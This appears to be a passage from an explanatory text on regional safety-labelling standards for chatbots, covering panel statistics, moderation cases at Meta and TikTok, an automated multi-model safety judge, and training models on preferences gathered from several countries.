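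A rule that treats an item as unsafe whenever one region's majority objects becomes stricter with every region the company adds. Suppose that one person in five in every country finds an answer unsafe. A panel of five will contain a majority for "unsafe" about 6% of the time. With three countries, at least one panel will object about 16% of the time, and with twelve countries, about 51%. A company that uses this rule therefore needs larger panels, or a second panel in the objecting country to confirm the result.

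Letting each region decide for itself avoids most of these trade-offs if the product can behave differently in different places. But each region's decision still depends on a small panel. In region C, where one of the five labels was "unsafe", there is still an 11% chance that most people would object, assuming every possible share of people objecting was equally likely beforehand.

### Objections to local standards

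**A local majority may be hostile to a local minority.** In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted pictures of words that people use to insult effeminate men. The caption said the aim was to reclaim the words, which Meta's policy allowed. Three moderators still decided that the post broke the rules. All the moderators who reviewed it were fluent in Arabic, so knowing the language was not enough. Meta restored the post only after an employee happened to flag it for another review, and it could not explain the mistakes because its moderators do not record their reasons.

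The Oversight Board recommended that Meta regularly consult the minorities whom slurs target, country by country. Meta has continued to remove posts in which people apply slurs to themselves or use them positively, and the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists appeals from five such users in 2026. Moderators also leave up abusive posts. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, describes the Board's February 2026 ruling against Meta's handling of two cases in which people had used monkey emojis to abuse Black people. The Board wanted such content to go to reviewers who know the language and region.

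A random local panel will often include nobody from the minority that an item is about. If the minority makes up 5% of the population, a panel of five will include nobody from it 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For these items, the company can recruit a separate panel from the minority and report its labels beside the majority's, much as it would for another region. The panel's members will also disagree among themselves. In some countries they could be in danger if anyone learned who they were, so the company may have to collect their labels without recording names.

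**Local law may conflict with human rights.** TikTok once had a general set of moderation rules, a "strict" set for conservative countries, and further rules for individual countries. Hern (2019), in *TikTok's local moderation guidelines ban pro-LGBT content*, reported that the rules for Turkey barred videos of gay couples holding hands, news about gay groups, and content about gay rights, as well as other behaviour that was legal and accepted in Turkey. These bans went well beyond what the law required. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, responded that it had retired the rules that May in favour of local moderators and policies.

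The Turkish rules show how easily "local standards" can become a guess by someone at head office about what a government or a conservative public might dislike. A guideline can make such guesses harder with a separate "illegal here" label that requires annotators, or the lawyers who advise them, to name the law. That label should not be used to train a safety classifier for other countries, since an item can be illegal in one place without being dangerous anywhere.

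Companies can also set a minimum that local rules may not override. TikTok's *Community Principles* (2023) promises regional versions of its rules on top of "a baseline of internationally recognized human rights". Grover (2025), in *Create, discover, and connect on TikTok with simpler and stronger Community Guidelines*, confirms that the company still applies its policies differently by region. The wording is sensible, but it doesn't show what moderators do in practice.

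The Oversight Board uses a more specific test, taken from an international treaty on civil and political rights. A restriction on speech must be clear enough for people to follow, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and be the least intrusive way of achieving that aim. Even apart from its mistake about reclaimed words, Meta failed the third part when it removed the Arabic post, because it took down all ten pictures over a word in one of them. A company could apply the same test to its own regional rules before sending them to annotators. Reasonable people will still disagree about what is proportionate, and when a law plainly requires a violation of rights, the company's leaders, rather than an annotator, should decide whether to comply.

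**A country contains more than one culture.** Parrish and colleagues accept that opinions within each of their locales vary by religion, ethnicity, dialect, class and generation, and that a single label cannot represent them all. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot answers that differed along one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, traditional to secular or survival to self-expression. In every country, substantial numbers of people preferred each of the four combinations of these values.

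This is a strong objection to treating "the Indian label" as what Indians think, but a weaker one to using countries at all, because laws and app settings often apply to whole countries. A company that keeps individual labels with the annotators' language, age and region can see which people a national rule suits badly.

**Multiple versions of a guideline take more work and are harder to compare.** Meta gave its moderators detailed guidance only in English, to standardise enforcement. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, that guidance changes so often that translations could lag behind it and lead to unreliable interpretations. This risk is real, but the Oversight Board pointed out that Meta's guidance often relied on features of American English that may not apply in Arabic, and recommended translating it.

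Local rules also go out of date. In January 2024 Meta added "tugeges" to its list of slurs for Swahili markets, as an insult to the Kikuyu, Kenya's largest ethnic group. A year or so later, its software removed a comment that dismissed a politician's statement as meant for "tugeges". The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* found that many Kenyans by then used the word for anyone blindly loyal to a politician, and that it arguably should not have been on the list even in 2024. Meta delisted the word in July 2025, after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after its author posted it.

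The best compromise is probably a common core with a short local annex for each country. With a ten-page core and twelve one-page annexes, the messaging company would have 22 pages to keep consistent, instead of 120 with twelve full guidelines of ten pages each. Each annex needs a named owner and a date for its next review, and the company can use bridge items to check whether the core still produces comparable labels.

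### An automated judge with local criteria

Local rules are expensive to apply by hand, so Parrish and colleagues built an automated judge for Pluralis from several language models of different families. Each model receives the user's text and picture, a description of the picture, the locale and the chatbot's answer. It reasons step by step, then labels the answer separately for safety and cultural appropriateness, and can choose "unsure" for either. If the main models disagree, another model breaks the tie. Local people settle the cases that remain unsure.

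The researchers used human labels to improve the instructions:

1. They set aside 70% of the labelled data for tuning and 30% for validation.
2. They compared the judge's verdicts on the first part with the human consensus, and grouped the mistakes by type. Examples included flagging too much Korean religious content and missing legal restrictions in Singapore.
3. An automatic procedure edited the instructions and added difficult cases to a set of worked examples, while human experts spot-checked the changes.
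4. They tested the new instructions on the other 30%, and repeated the process until disagreement with people fell below a target.

Tuning raised accuracy by 4.7% for safety and 18.9% for appropriateness. These are relative gains, so an accuracy of 70% would have risen to about 73% for safety and 83% for appropriateness. The larger gain for appropriateness suggests that the original instructions left out more about appropriateness than about safety. If the gains were measured on the same 30% of the data that determined when to stop tuning, they are probably a little too high.

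For chatbots with few violations, the judge also missed between 61% and 68% of the violations that people had found. High accuracy can hide this. If 50 of 1,000 answers are violations and the judge misses 33 of them but makes no other mistakes, it still labels nearly 97% of the answers correctly. A company that relied on this judge would greatly underestimate how often a fairly safe chatbot produces violations.

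The result can also depend on which model is the judge. One chatbot's answers to Hindi prompts earned "Excellent" for safety from the combined judge, but would have earned "Poor" from the strictest model. Parrish and colleagues therefore describe the judge as a tool for sorting and analysing answers, not as a replacement for local annotators. This fits Saakyan and colleagues' earlier finding that language models do not reliably stand in for these annotators.

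A judge made of several models, like the model panels in an audit, can't catch a mistake that all its models make. In a separate test, the researchers showed three leading chatbots a picture of camphor cubes, which are poisonous, and asked in Tamil, "Can I eat this?" All three mistook the cubes for sugar. A company should therefore have local people check a random sample of the verdicts the models agree on, as well as the disputed ones.

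### Training on preferences from several countries

Chatbot developers also have to combine labels, and many do so by averaging. *HelpSteer2*, a dataset of ratings for chatbot answers, at first contained only the mean of five annotators' scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) welcomes a later version that includes the individual scores. It cites research showing that when developers combine labels, a model earns the same reward for a decisive choice whether annotators agreed or were split. It also cites an analysis that found the makers of major models had virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

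Keeping each annotator's country in the data does not help if all the answers they choose from express the same values. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If both candidate answers are secular, annotators cannot show this preference by choosing between them.

Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. They gave 21 language models the prompts from their survey. Almost all the models' English answers were secular and favoured self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When they drew four answers from one model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. The share rose to 60% when they told the model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values".

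The difference also affected training. The researchers tried four common methods of steering a model towards traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values. All four worked poorly with the original answers in PRISM, even though those came from 21 different models, and much better with the deliberately varied answers. The experiment tested values rather than countries, but a company that wants to learn regional preferences will face the same obstacle.

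Zhang and colleagues then used varied answers to collect *Community Alignment*, which contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries as the survey. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so developers can study how opinions vary instead of inferring a national view from one person. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which could help developers tell a difference in values from a misreading.

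Other researchers have tried to cover more countries without hiring annotators in all of them. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from surveys that asked representative samples of people about their values. It took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and used language models to turn each person's answers into imaginary requests to a chatbot, each with one reply the person would presumably like and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 comparisons. The respondents never saw them, so the data depends on preferences that the models inferred from survey answers.

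The researchers trained a separate copy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They then compared the values in each copy's answers with scores from an older survey of managers in the same country. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%. Training on *Community Alignment* helped somewhat for India but not for Brazil.

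Human evaluators in India and Japan also noticed the change, choosing the trained model's answer over the original's as more typical of their country's values about 70% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance. The researchers had picked prompts on which the two models differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker in ordinary use. Judging an answer more typical is also different from judging it better, and an evaluator may well prefer the less typical one.

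The trained models remained similar to each other, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' value scores. A different training method raised this to 30%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a change that all five models shared, such as a general move away from American values, rather than from learning what distinguishes Japan from Zimbabwe. A developer can check for this by also testing each country's model against the other countries' scores.

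*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a check that can be run earlier, on the reward model. The researchers train reward models on PRISM ratings from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They then give each model a survey question with the possible answers and check whether it ranks the answers by their popularity in that country. This test takes few resources, but it measures opinions on world affairs, which may reveal little about how people there judge a rude joke.

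The data can also be divided by traits other than country, such as gender. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different social groups' preferences behaved differently. So a developer who trained one model per country might still produce a chatbot that suits mainly the men or mainly the women among that country's annotators.

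The objections to local standards apply even more strongly to training on local preferences, because the model will generate arguments for whatever views it has learned. If a survey respondent believed that men have more right to a job than women, or that bribery can be justified, Agarwal and colleagues generated replies defending that view. Yet the trained models' answers on equality between men and women hardly moved towards the national scores. The researchers suggest that earlier safety training may have limited the change. If so, a developer who considers this effect a fault would have to remove it deliberately, while keeping it as a safeguard would mean applying a common rule to every country.
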